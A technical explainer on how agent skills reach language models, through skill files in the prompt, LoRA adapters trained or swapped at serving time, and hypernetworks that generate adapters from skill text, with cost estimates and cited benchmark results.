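GPT-5.5, running in Claude Code, opened the right skill in 97 percent of runs, but after opening it met only about 62 percent of the skill's requirements, weighted by importance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed skills almost as well after opening them, but it opened the right one in only 32 percent of runs, compared with 65 percent when it ran in Codex. The harness therefore strongly affected whether the model used the skill at all. When Han and colleagues put the full skill text into the context from the start, models used the right skill more often but followed it no more closely.

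They also compared 779 runs with runs of the same model on the same task without skills. When a model followed a skill poorly, it completed less of the task than it did with no skill. Han and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to the skill's tools or format and then failing to carry them through. That is plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if skills were harmless. Sorting runs by how well the model followed the skill puts runs that went badly for any reason into the bottom group, and the comparison runs weren't sorted this way.

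A written procedure can't give a model the ability to carry it out. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which gained the least in SkillsBench, solved 30 percent of tasks in the runs where it opened a skill, compared with 68 percent for GPT-5.5 in the same harness. A script can get around this limit for some steps. For example, a model that sorts long lists unreliably can run a sorting program, so it only has to know when to run the program.

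### What a 2,000-token skill costs

Li and colleagues found that the median SKILL.md holds about 1,200 tokens, so 2,000 is an ordinary size. Because each request carries the whole conversation again, an agent that works for 30 steps with such a skill in its context sends

$$30 \times 2{,}000 = 60{,}000$$

tokens of skill text. If the model opens the skill late, so that only the last 20 requests contain it, the total is 40,000.

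With prompt caching, the server doesn't have to process the skill again in the other 29 requests. If a provider charges a fraction $r$ of the normal price for cached tokens, the skill costs as much as $2{,}000\,(1 + 29r)$ tokens at the normal price. For example, if $r = 0.1$ and storing the cache is free, that is 7,800 tokens instead of 60,000. The saving disappears if any text before the skill changes or if the cache expires. A cache with a five-minute limit could expire while a ten-minute software test runs between two steps.

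Caching doesn't make the context any shorter. The 2,000 tokens still count toward the model's maximum, and in Llama-3.1-8B their keys and values occupy about 250 MiB of memory. (Converting the skill into weights would avoid this.) They also compete for attention, because the weights that attention gives to all positions must add up to one:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ measures how well position $i$ matches the current query. One relevant token with a score of 8 among 2,000 others with a score of 0 gets 60 percent of the attention. Adding another 2,000 tokens with a score of 0 reduces its share to 43 percent. Trained models can give irrelevant text scores much lower than 0, so the real loss may be small. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested this with 31 web-development skills and found that models differ. For some, irrelevant text of the same length as a skill caused most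 of the harm that the skill did. Others handled the extra length but did slightly worse because of the skill's content.

On long tasks, the text of a skill accounts for a small share of the tokens an agent uses. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 used about 1.2 million tokens per run in the OpenHands harness, so 60,000 tokens of skill text would be 5 percent of the total. The skill's effect on how the agent works matters more. In the same harness, skills reduced Claude Opus 4.7's usage from 1.8 to 1.1 million tokens per run and its cost from $10.99 to $6.37, presumably because it pursued fewer dead ends. Gemini 3.1 Pro's usage rose from 1.8 to 4.0 million tokens with skills.

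A skill given as text affects the model only while the text is in the context. Li and colleagues' settings include an 8,000-token window that drops the oldest turns. With such a window, an agent that reads a skill at the start of a long job loses the instructions partway through unless it opens the file again. If it doesn't, the context contains only as much of the procedure as the agent's recent work shows.

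## Training small weight sets and swapping them on a running model

A skill written as a 2,000-token prompt takes up context in every request that includes it. Training can put the same procedure into the weights, so the prompt doesn't have to mention it. But retraining a whole model of 8 billion parameters produces another 16 gigabytes of weights for every skill or persona. A LoRA adapter is much smaller, often tens of megabytes, and a server can attach or remove one in milliseconds. Swapping adapters in the middle of a long conversation takes much more time than attaching the new one.

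### The mathematics of LoRA

Take a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning, which lets training change every weight, can alter all 16,777,216 of its entries. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which dates from 2021, leaves $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, so $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ and the constant $\alpha$ are choices that people make before training. With $r = 8$, the two thin matrices have

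$$8 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$$

entries between them, or 0.39 percent of the entries in $W$.

To see what this restriction rules out, write $a_i$ for the rows of $A$ and $b_i$ for the columns of $B$. For an activation $h$, the adapter adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAh = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i\cdot h)\,b_i$$

Each $a_i\cdot h$ is a number that measures how far $h$ points in one direction, and it sets how much of $b_i$ the layer adds. A rank-8 update can therefore respond to only eight features of its input and push the output in only eight directions, though training determines which ones. Suppose $a_1\cdot h$ is 5 for a greeting and 0.1 for a line of Python. The adapter then adds fifty times as much of $b_1$ for the greeting.

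The low-rank update compresses well because each of its 4,096 rows is a mixture of the same eight rows. Normally almost none of its values are zero, although *How to serve 10,000 fine-tuned LLMs from a single GPU*, an article from the model-hosting company Baseten, explains low rank by claiming that most of them are.

Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. Let $g$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output, meaning the direction in which the error rises fastest. The chain rule then gives

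$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,g\,(Ah)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}g\,h^{\top}$$

While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, so the first step changes only $B$. Changes to $A$ start to matter as $B$ grows. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows that dividing by $r$ makes the expected first update equally large at every rank. The same learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the numbers in $A$ and $B$, therefore works for most ranks. In the lab's experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

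The lab also worked out how much computation LoRA saves. For an $N \times N$ matrix, full fine-tuning needs $N^2$ multiplications to process an activation, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ to find the gradient for $W$. LoRA skips the last of these and spends $6Nr$ on the thin matrices instead:

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

For $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, that is 67 percent. The memory saving is larger. Full fine-tuning stores a gradient and several running averages for every weight, so it usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model. LoRA stores these values only for $A$ and $B$.

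### What a training run takes

In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 3B to work as a travel agent. They drew the booking procedure as a flowchart with 14 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,912 conversations that took different paths through it. They trained the model only on the conversations, so it had to learn the procedure from them. A rank-16 adapter for this model has 13 million parameters, 0.4 percent as many as the model itself. They trained for 20 passes through the data, though a rank-32 adapter's error on unseen conversations was lowest after the third.

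We can estimate the time for such a run. Training with LoRA takes about four arithmetic operations per model weight for each token. If a conversation averages 1,000 tokens, three passes cover 5.7 million tokens and take

$$4 \times 3.1\times10^{9} \times 5.7\times10^{6} \approx 7\times10^{16}$$

operations. A single GPU, the type of processor that runs these models, would finish in 12 minutes if it sustained $10^{14}$ operations per second. All 20 passes would take about 80 minutes and cost $4 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The conversation length, speed and price are assumptions, but even if the length and the speed are both off by a factor of two, the run fits into a working day.

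Training time grows in proportion to the amount of data. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. At the same assumed speed, one pass through this data would take just under six hours, and their best adapter for it needed four passes.

People rarely get a good adapter from a single run. When Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, compared two kinds of adapter on seven tasks and four models, they tried four ranks and five learning rates for each combination and kept the best. That made 1,120 runs for 56 usable adapters. The examples cost something too, and for a small adapter, writing and checking 1,912 conversations may well cost more than training on them. Preparation therefore takes hours or days, against seconds for a persona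 prompt. (Some newer methods generate an adapter without a training run.)

### What an adapter can learn

The paper that introduced LoRA reported that it matched or beat full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suspected that the early test tasks had been too easy, and chose code and mathematics instead. After training on the programming questions, they measured how often the model solved the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks:

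| Method | Problems solved | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8% | 4 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7% | 4 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8% | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 49.7% | 8 |

A high enough rank closed the gap with full fine-tuning here, but not when the model was trained on 20 billion tokens of raw code, where rank 256 reached 22.4 percent and full fine-tuning reached 26.3 percent.

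LoRA preserved more of what the model already knew than full fine-tuning did, though adapters that change the model more also make it forget more. On three tests of common sense and school science, the model averaged 50.9 percent after rank-64 LoRA training on the programming questions and 41.4 percent after full fine-tuning. The advantage nearly vanished for mathematics at rank 256, where the model averaged 56.7 percent with LoRA and 55.9 percent with full fine-tuning.

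In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every condition. LoRA improved as fast as full fine-tuning until the adapter ran out of capacity, provided that the adapter covered all the layers, especially their feed-forward parts. An adapter on only the attention parts did worse than one on only the feed-forward parts, even though both had about 250 million numbers. Using a large batch of examples in each training step hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

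The lab estimates an adapter's capacity in bits. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical training text contains about 1 bit per token that the model can't already predict. An adapter of rank 256 on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters. Size is proportional to rank, so a rank-8 adapter has about 22 million, which can store about 44 million bits, or about 44 million tokens of text. Learning a skill from that much text should take less capacity, because it doesn't require memorizing the examples.

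The estimate is a poor guide to performance, though. Biderman and colleagues' rank-16 adapter had about 40 million parameters, enough by this estimate to store all 73 million tokens of their programming data, but the model with the adapter still solved 14 percentage points fewer problems than the fully fine-tuned model. The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies after very long training, and a few passes over the data may store far less.

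Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. Each attempt at a problem ends in one reward, which carries roughly one bit of information however long the attempt was. In one run, the lab used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, and in these tests rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning.

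For supervised training, the lab compared methods by how well the model predicted text, which need not match how well it does a job. In Dennis and colleagues' travel task, the rank-32 adapter predicted unseen conversations better than full fine-tuning did (an error of 0.81 per token against 0.89) and was a much worse travel agent. The researchers had Claude play 200 customers and then grade each conversation from 1 to 5 on whether the agent had followed the procedure. They repeated the test with an 8-billion-parameter model on support for the video-call program Zoom and on insurance claims:

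| Procedure | Steps in the chart | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The travel adapters finished at least 95 percent of conversations, but often by skipping a decision or ending too early. A customer might not notice until the booking turned out to be wrong.

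Dennis and colleagues conclude that procedures don't fit into a low-rank update. Their behavioural result is strong, because a second judge, GPT-4.1, ranked the methods in the same order, though it scored the travel adapters more leniently (3.10 to 3.69). Their explanation for it is less secure, because they used one learning rate throughout and set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, which kept $\alpha/r$ at 2 instead of letting it shrink. By Thinking Machines Lab's argument, this made the first update at rank 128 about eight times as large as at rank 16. Oversized steps could explain why the travel scores fell as the rank rose. The researchers reply that another learning rate wouldn't have helped because the LoRA runs had converged, but a run may converge to a different result at a different rate.

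They also compared the fully fine-tuned weights with the originals and calculated how closely a rank-128 matrix could copy the difference. The best copy captured 43 to 51 percent of it, measured by the sum of the squared entries, so a rank-128 adapter can't reproduce that update. A different update of lower rank might still produce the same behaviour.

Other results are mixed on whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems of increasing length. Adapters of rank 8 and 64 both mastered length 128, the same as full fine-tuning. Rank 8 needed 56 percent more training steps, though each condition had only one run. A task with many reasoning steps can therefore still be within LoRA's reach. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a 2022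 comparison, with 10 to 20 runs per method, in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

*Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) directly tested converting skill text into weights. With an adapter, small models planned how to use a set of software tools without descriptions in the prompt, and did better than the original models did with them. Quality peaked at rank 32 and fell slightly at 64. Adapters forget less than full fine-tuning does, but accuracy on general multiple-choice tests still dropped to about 80 percent of its former level in Gemma 4 E4B and to 61 percent in Qwen3-4B.

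A persona is the easier case. Dennis and colleagues themselves accept that LoRA works for style and for following instructions, and a persona mostly consists of those. For a procedure with many branches, the only reassuring test is one that goes down each branch. (Training on a narrow task can also change a model's character in ways that nobody intended.)

### Merging an adapter or keeping it separate

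A server can use an adapter in either of two ways, which are the two sides of

$$\left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)h = Wh + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B(Ah)$$

On the left, the server adds the update to $W$ once and saves the result. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, but each persona needs its own full set of weights. On the right, the server leaves $W$ unchanged, computes $Ah$ and then $B(Ah)$ for each token, and adds the result to $Wh$. At rank 8, this takes 65,536 multiplications in addition to the 16.8 million for $Wh$.

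Keeping the adapter separate makes it exactly reversible. The server never writes to $W$, so the base weights are bit-for-bit unchanged when it stops adding the second term.

Undoing a merge by subtraction is less reliable because of rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a format in which the numbers closest to 1 are about 0.9961 and 1.0078. Suppose a weight is 1 and the update adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, rounds back to 1, so the merge has no effect on this weight. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961. The restored weight then differs from the original by more than the update itself. An operator who keeps a copy of the original weights can restore them exactly.

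Unloading a weight set restores only the weights. As with a deleted persona prompt, the replies the model has already written stay in the context and keep influencing it.

### Adding, scaling and subtracting updates

Since an adapter is a term in a sum, people can also do arithmetic with it. A multiplier below 1 weakens a persona and a larger one exaggerates it. Researchers use the name "task arithmetic" for scaling, adding and subtracting updates like this. To combine a persona adapter $P$ and a skill adapter $S$, one can use

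$$W' = W + m_P\,\Delta_P + m_S\,\Delta_S$$

where each $\Delta$ is an adapter's full update, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Two rank-8 adapters combine exactly into one of rank 16 if the software places their $B$ matrices side by side and stacks their $A$ matrices. Adding the thin matrices directly is a tempting shortcut, and it goes wrong:

$$(B_P + B_S)(A_P + A_S) = B_PA_P + B_SA_S + B_PA_S + B_SA_P$$

The last two terms are spurious. When the input has the features that should trigger the skill, $B_PA_S$ pushes the output toward the persona, so a tax form might make the model talk more like a pirate.

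Even a correct sum is exact only within a single matrix. A model applies many matrices in succession, and for two of them, leaving out the nonlinear steps in between,

$$(W_2 + \Delta_2)(W_1 + \Delta_1)h = W_2W_1h + W_2\Delta_1h + \Delta_2W_1h + \Delta_2\Delta_1h$$

If each $\Delta$ is the sum of a persona update and a skill update, the last term includes the persona's change in one layer acting on the skill's change in another. Neither training run included that combination, so the model hasn't been trained to produce sensible results from it.

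The same term limits how far we can scale the updates. If we multiply both updates by $m$, the two middle terms grow in proportion to $m$, but the last one grows with $m^2$. Suppose the intended effect has size 10 and the interaction has size 1. With $m = 3$, they grow to 30 and 9. This may partly explain why strong interventions make models incoherent, an effect Xu and colleagues observed.

Subtracting an adapter ($m = -1$) changes the sign of the middle terms but not the last term, because $(-\Delta_2)(-\Delta_1) = \Delta_2\Delta_1$. Subtracting a rudeness adapter therefore doesn't exactly reverse its effect, and the result may not be polite.

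Combinations should work best when the adapters respond to different inputs, so that $A_S h$ is near zero wherever the persona matters, and vice versa. Two skills for unrelated tasks might nearly meet this condition. But a persona affects every answer, so its adapter will also be active during the tax calculation. We can't work out from the algebra how large the interference is in a trained model, so anyone who combines two adapters should test the persona and the skill again afterwards.

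### Serving many adapters from one model

A company with 500 customers might want 500 adapters on one base model. If the server handled each customer's requests separately, most of its capacity would go to waste, since a GPU is efficient only when it processes many requests in one batch. For request $i$ with adapter $k$, the computation is

$$y_i = Wh_i + \frac{\alpha_k}{r_k}\,B_k(A_kh_i)$$

Most of the computation is in $Wh_i$, which uses the same matrix for every request, so the server can compute it for the whole batch at once. Punica, a system from 2023, added a GPU program that also computes the small adapter terms for different adapters in a single operation. S-LoRA, from the same year, keeps thousands of adapters in the server's main memory and copies only the active ones to the GPU. It stores them there in the same pool of small memory blocks as the key-value cache, so the two kinds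 of data can share the space without leaving gaps too small to use.

Customers can slow each other down in such a system. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) identifies differences in adapter rank as one cause. The batching programs plan their work around the largest rank in the batch, so a request with a small adapter has to wait for one with a large adapter. When rank-8 and rank-128 adapters were served together on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the slowest 5 percent of rank-8 requests waited at least 84 percent longer for their first token than the slowest 5 percent on a server with only rank-8 adapters.

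Large adapters are slower than small ones even when they run alone. With a 2,000-token prompt, prefill took 2.7 times as long at rank 128 as at rank 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-128 adapter adds only about 6 percent more multiplications, so most of the delay presumably comes from moving and scheduling the adapter's small matrices.

Jaiswal and colleagues' remedy, LoRAServe, puts adapters of similar rank on the same servers and moves them as demand changes. On request records from a large unnamed company, it handled the same load with half as many GPUs as S-LoRA and 17 percent fewer than Toppings, a newer system. The company had over a thousand adapters in service, but for one model in one region, five of them received more than 70 percent of the requests. It makes sense to merge each adapter that busy into its own copy of the model and let the rest share copies.

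### How long loading takes

Baseten claims that a server can load an adapter from its ordinary memory to the GPU in 1 to 2 milliseconds. The company's own calculation uses a 16-megabyte adapter and a connection that carries 10 gigabytes per second, which gives about 1.6 milliseconds. Sixteen megabytes is the small end of the range, however. The 22 million numbers of a rank-8 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B take up 44 megabytes at two bytes each. Baseten puts the speed of such connections at 10 to 50 gigabytes per second:

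| Adapter | Size | At 10 GB/s | At 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten's example | 16 MB | 1.6 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Rank 8, all layers of Llama-3.1-8B | 44 MB | 4.4 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Rank 128, all layers of Llama-3.1-8B | 700 MB | 70 ms | 14 ms |
| 1 percent of a 200-billion-parameter model | 2 GB | 200 ms | 40 ms |

The last row uses Jaiswal and colleagues' estimate for a large general-purpose model stored at one byte per parameter. These times assume an otherwise idle connection and exclude software delay. The vendor's claim is therefore right for small adapters on small models and for 44 megabytes on a fast connection, but wrong by a factor of ten or more for large adapters. The adapter must also already be in the server's memory. Baseten gives 10 to 100 milliseconds for loading from disk and about 100 milliseconds for loading from the network.

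The claim of "10,000 fine-tuned LLMs from a single GPU" also needs qualifying. Baseten divides the server's 234 gigabytes of memory by 16 megabytes per adapter. If each adapter took 44 megabytes, about 5,300 would fit. The number in use at any moment also can't exceed the number of requests in the batch, which is 16 in Baseten's example.

### The catch in a mid-conversation swap

If an operator switches from the base model to a tax adapter 8,000 tokens into a conversation, the key-value cache still holds keys that the server computed as $W_K h$, but the adapted model would have computed $(W_K + \Delta_K)h$. Even an adapter that doesn't change the key and value matrices changes the residual stream, and therefore the inputs from which later layers compute their keys and values. To get the answer the adapted model would give, the server has to discard the cache and process all 8,000 tokens again.

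*Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) measured this delay on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. With an 8,000-token context, the first token of the answer arrived after 486 milliseconds, about a hundred times as long as copying a 44-megabyte adapter over the slower connection. A server can therefore swap adapters in milliseconds at the start of a conversation, but later on only if it can keep the cache.

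One option is to keep the old cache despite the mismatch, which Rajput tried with ordinary adapters. The wait fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds, but the score on questions about the 8,000-token text fell from 72.5 to 67.9 out of 100. On school mathematics problems with shorter prompts, accuracy fell from 54.4 to 49.8 percent. A second adapter, trained from a different random start, lost only 0.8 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. With the old cache, the model also wrote longer solutions to the mathematics problems and took longer to finish them, despite starting sooner.

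Greenewald and colleagues at IBM changed the adapter instead. Their activated LoRA, or aLoRA, leaves the weights alone for every token before a short activation phrase and applies the update only from that phrase on:

$$k_t = W_K h_t + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < p \\ \Delta_K h_t & \text{if } t \ge p \end{cases}$$

Here $k_t$ is the key for the token at position $t$, $h_t$ is that token's activation, and the phrase starts at position $p$. The queries and values follow the same pattern. The keys and values for the earlier text are identical to the base model's, so the adapter can start from the existing cache. Training uses the same rule, so the adapter learns to work with text the base model has processed. Several adapters can share one cache, for example when one checks an answer for errors and another estimates how certain the answer is.

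In tests on seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, the adapter's step ran 2 to 7 times as fast with activated LoRA as with ordinary LoRA for prompts of 250 tokens, and up to 35 times as fast for the longest prompts. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) adds the method to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and tests it on models of up to 123 billion parameters. With prompts of 65,000 tokens, the adapter's step ran up to 58 times as fast, and its first token came over 100 times sooner.

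In both studies the adapter wrote only 16 tokens, which is typical of a checker that returns a score. A persona that writes 500-token replies would spend most of its time generating them, so reusing the cache would save a smaller share of the total time. The base model also can't reuse the adapter's keys and values for those replies, so it has to process them again when it takes over.

Li and colleagues used random adapters, so their tests could measure speed but not quality. Greenewald and colleagues did test quality, and found that ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 points higher than aLoRA on average across 28 combinations of task and model. Individual results varied widely, so the average doesn't show how well a particular adapter will work. On a task with altered Hindi sentences, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86 percent with LoRA and 35 percent with aLoRA, while on writing questions about social situations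 it scored 52 percent with LoRA and 89 percent with aLoRA. The two methods were close on more carefully prepared tasks. For example, a detector for jailbreak attempts was right 94.3 percent of the time with LoRA and 92.5 percent with aLoRA.

An aLoRA adapter also can't reinterpret the earlier conversation, because the base model has already encoded it. Greenewald and colleagues found that the adapter sometimes needs a higher rank to compensate. And an operator has to train it as an aLoRA adapter from the start.

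Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, deal with a related problem, an adapter that keeps receiving updates while people are using it. They adapt only the model's last layer and keep $A$ fixed, so that each new version changes only $B$ in the key and value updates. Let $u$ be the input to that layer for an earlier token. Since nothing below the last layer ever changes, $u$ stays the same in every version, and so do $W_Ku$ and $Au$. The server stores both and can build the new key from them:

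$$k_{\text{new}} = W_Ku + s\,B_{\text{new}}(Au)$$

$s$ is the scaling constant, and the formula leaves out a fixed bias and the usual adjustment for the token's position. On a 3-billion-parameter model with a history of about 32,700 tokens, updating the cache took 18 milliseconds, while reprocessing the history took 919. For 32 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, the speedup was 69-fold.

Those figures cover only the update itself. The server also does a little extra work for every token it generates, so the total saving was 3.9 percent with an update every 128 tokens, and Huang and colleagues estimate that it disappears when updates are around 600 tokens apart. They used random updates and didn't test whether an adapter confined to the last layer can learn anything useful. Given how much Thinking Machines Lab's adapters depended on covering all the layers, there is reason to doubt that a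 last-layer adapter could learn a demanding skill.

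## Generating a weight set from a description in one pass

Dennis and colleagues had their travel-booking procedure as a flowchart, but they needed example conversations and a training run to make an adapter. A hypernetwork, an idea that dates from 2016, is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network or an internal adjustment to it. Given the text of a skill, it can output an adapter in one pass, without example conversations or a training run for that skill. Models often do better with these adapters than with the same text in the prompt, but it is less clear that the improvement comes from the content of the text.

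### How a text becomes an adapter

Li and Chen (2026), in *SKILL2STEER*, describe a typical design, built around Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers:

1. The software adds 16 trainable "memory tokens" to the end of the skill text and runs the frozen language model on the whole sequence. Through attention, the memory tokens take in information from the text.
2. The software keeps the vectors at those 16 positions from every layer. That makes 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.
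3. A smaller transformer with 537 million parameters mixes the 576 vectors, so its output for one layer can depend on information from all the others.
4. For each layer, eight of the resulting 16 vectors become the rows of one thin matrix, and the other eight become the columns of a second.

The two matrices have the same form as a rank-8 LoRA update. Li and Chen apply them to the residual stream, while most other systems add theirs to the weights.

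Ordinary training searches for the best adapter for one skill. Training a hypernetwork means searching for one set of hypernetwork weights $\phi$ that gives good adapters for many skills:

$$\Delta_s = \arg\min_{\Delta} L_s(\Delta) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_s L_s\big(G_\phi(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the text of a skill, $L_s$ is the error on examples of that skill, and $G_\phi(s)$ is the adapter that the hypernetwork generates. By the chain rule,

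$$\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial \phi} = \left(\frac{\partial G_\phi(s)}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial \Delta_s}$$

The last factor is the gradient that ordinary LoRA training would use to adjust the adapter. Here, training backpropagates it to the hypernetwork and adjusts the hypernetwork instead, which will then generate a slightly better adapter for this text and perhaps for similar ones.

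Someone still has to do the slow training, but only once per base model, and before anyone knows which skills people will want. We can estimate how much work that is. *LatentSkill* (2026), which presents a hypernetwork for agent skills, describes a first training stage with ten passes over 300 million tokens. Processing each document once to generate the adapter and once more to train on it takes about six operations per model weight and token:

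$$6 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 3\times10^{9} \approx 1.4\times10^{20}$$

At the speed assumed in the previous section, eight GPUs would need about 50 hours. The same computation would be enough for about 800 ordinary runs, each using as much data as three passes over the travel conversations. Afterwards, generating an adapter from a 2,000-token skill takes about a third of a second, and the user doesn't have to supply any examples. Loading a generated adapter takes as long as loading a trained one of the same size, and switching in the middle of a conversation causes the same key-value cache problem.

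### From task descriptions to skills

Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn et al., 2025) uses a text encoder to turn a short description of a task into a vector. A small network then produces each pair of thin matrices from that vector and a code for the layer and weight matrix that the pair updates. *LatentSkill* points out that this method doesn't model how the updates in different layers interact. The vector can probably identify a task well enough, but it leaves little room for the details of a long procedure.

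Doc-to-LoRA, from the same group in 2026, generates an adapter from a whole document. The adapted model is trained to answer questions as the original model would with the document in its context. The hypernetwork compresses the document's activations into a fixed number of vectors and decodes those vectors into an adapter. It splits a long document into chunks and joins their adapters into one of higher rank. SHINE, also from 2026, has the same purpose but uses memory tokens in every layer, as in the design above.

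Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, tested Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, without giving the model the passage. They scored the word overlap between each answer and the reference answer from 0 to 100. Gemma-2-2B with Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8, and Qwen3-8B with SHINE scored 56.8. The base models differ, so these scores can't be used to rank the two methods.

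Skills are harder to encode in an adapter than passages, because the model has to act on them. In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found that SHINE's adapters handled skills poorly. They tested the adapters on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as finding a tomato, heating it and putting it on a counter. Qwen3-8B won 56.6 percent of the games without a skill and 18.6 percent with a SHINE adapter.

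Part of the problem was that SHINE's later training had made it worse at retaining details. Zhao and colleagues had the adapted model reproduce passages of the skill from which the adapter was generated. After SHINE's first training stage, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability above 91 percent. After the later stage, the typical probability for behavioural instructions was 57 percent in documents of mixed length and 42 percent in long ones.

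They therefore trained SHINE further, in three stages. In the first, the adapted model reproduces skill documents, of which they collected about 101,000, and training gives extra weight to code, steps and instructions. The second uses about 115,000 examples of a skill in use, including household games like those in ALFWorld. The last uses about 12,700 records from OpenCode, a harness for programming agents. On ALFWorld, after the second stage, the percentages of games won were:

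| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 56.6 | 26.6 | 57.3 |
| Skill in the prompt | 75.9 | 24.5 | 63.5 |
| One ordinary adapter for all games, no skill text | 91.2 | 82.1 | 94.5 |
| Adapter generated from the skill | 93.4 | 90.2 | 95.3 |

The generated adapters easily beat the prompt. But one ordinary adapter, trained on ALFWorld games without any skill text, did nearly as well in two of the three models. For Qwen3-8B the difference was six games out of 274. Most of the improvement evidently came from practice at the game rather than from the skill document.

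On SkillEval, a set of 100 more realistic tasks in OpenCode, the gains were small. Qwen3-8B scored 48.9 with generated adapters, 42.5 with skills in the prompt and 43.6 with no skills. Qwen3.5-4B scored about 58 in all three conditions, and Qwen3.5-9B gained 2 to 3 points. The researchers also left out one training stage at a time for Qwen3.5-9B. Without the stage that stores skill documents, the score fell by 3.3 points. Without the second stage, where the model practises using skills, it fell by 13.0 points, well below the score with no skill.

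Because generation is so fast, a system can also make a new adapter between two attempts at the same task. In *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same model or a second one writes down what went wrong after each failure, and a hypernetwork turns those notes into an adapter that replaces the previous one. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B's success rate was 13.9 percentage points higher with this method than with Reflexion, an earlier method that puts such notes in the prompt. The gain alone doesn't show that the model used the specific advice in the notes, because any new adapter changes how the model acts on the next attempt.

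### LatentSkill and its eight skills

*LatentSkill* also starts from SHINE's architecture, with Qwen3-8B as the frozen model. The rank-8 adapters cover seven matrices in every layer. In the first training stage, the hypernetwork receives one of about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub and generates an adapter. The model then has to write out the document with that adapter. Half of the time, the hypernetwork receives only the beginning and the model has to complete the document. The model never has the text in its context, so it depends on the adapter for anything it can't guess.

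The second stage teaches the hypernetwork to produce adapters that help with tasks. Its examples are 237 ALFWorld games and 500 search tasks completed by OpenAI's o3, a stronger model. For each one, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from the matching skill, and training lowers

$$L = -\sum_t \log p\big(y_t^{*} \mid x_t;\ \theta + m\,G_\phi(s)\big)$$

where $y_t^{*}$ is what o3 wrote at step $t$, $x_t$ is the history of the task up to then, $\theta$ is the frozen weights and $m$ is the adapter's strength. The same adapter has to serve for every step of a task.

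ALFWorld has 140 "seen" test games and 134 "unseen" ones. The table gives the percentage that Qwen3-8B won and the average number of tokens it had to process before each move:

| Condition | Seen | Unseen | Tokens per move (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6 | 47.0 | 440 |
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 | 1,210 |
| One trained adapter for all skills, skill in the prompt | 45.0 | 47.8 | 1,340 |
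| A separately trained adapter for each skill | 45.7 | 50.0 | 600 |
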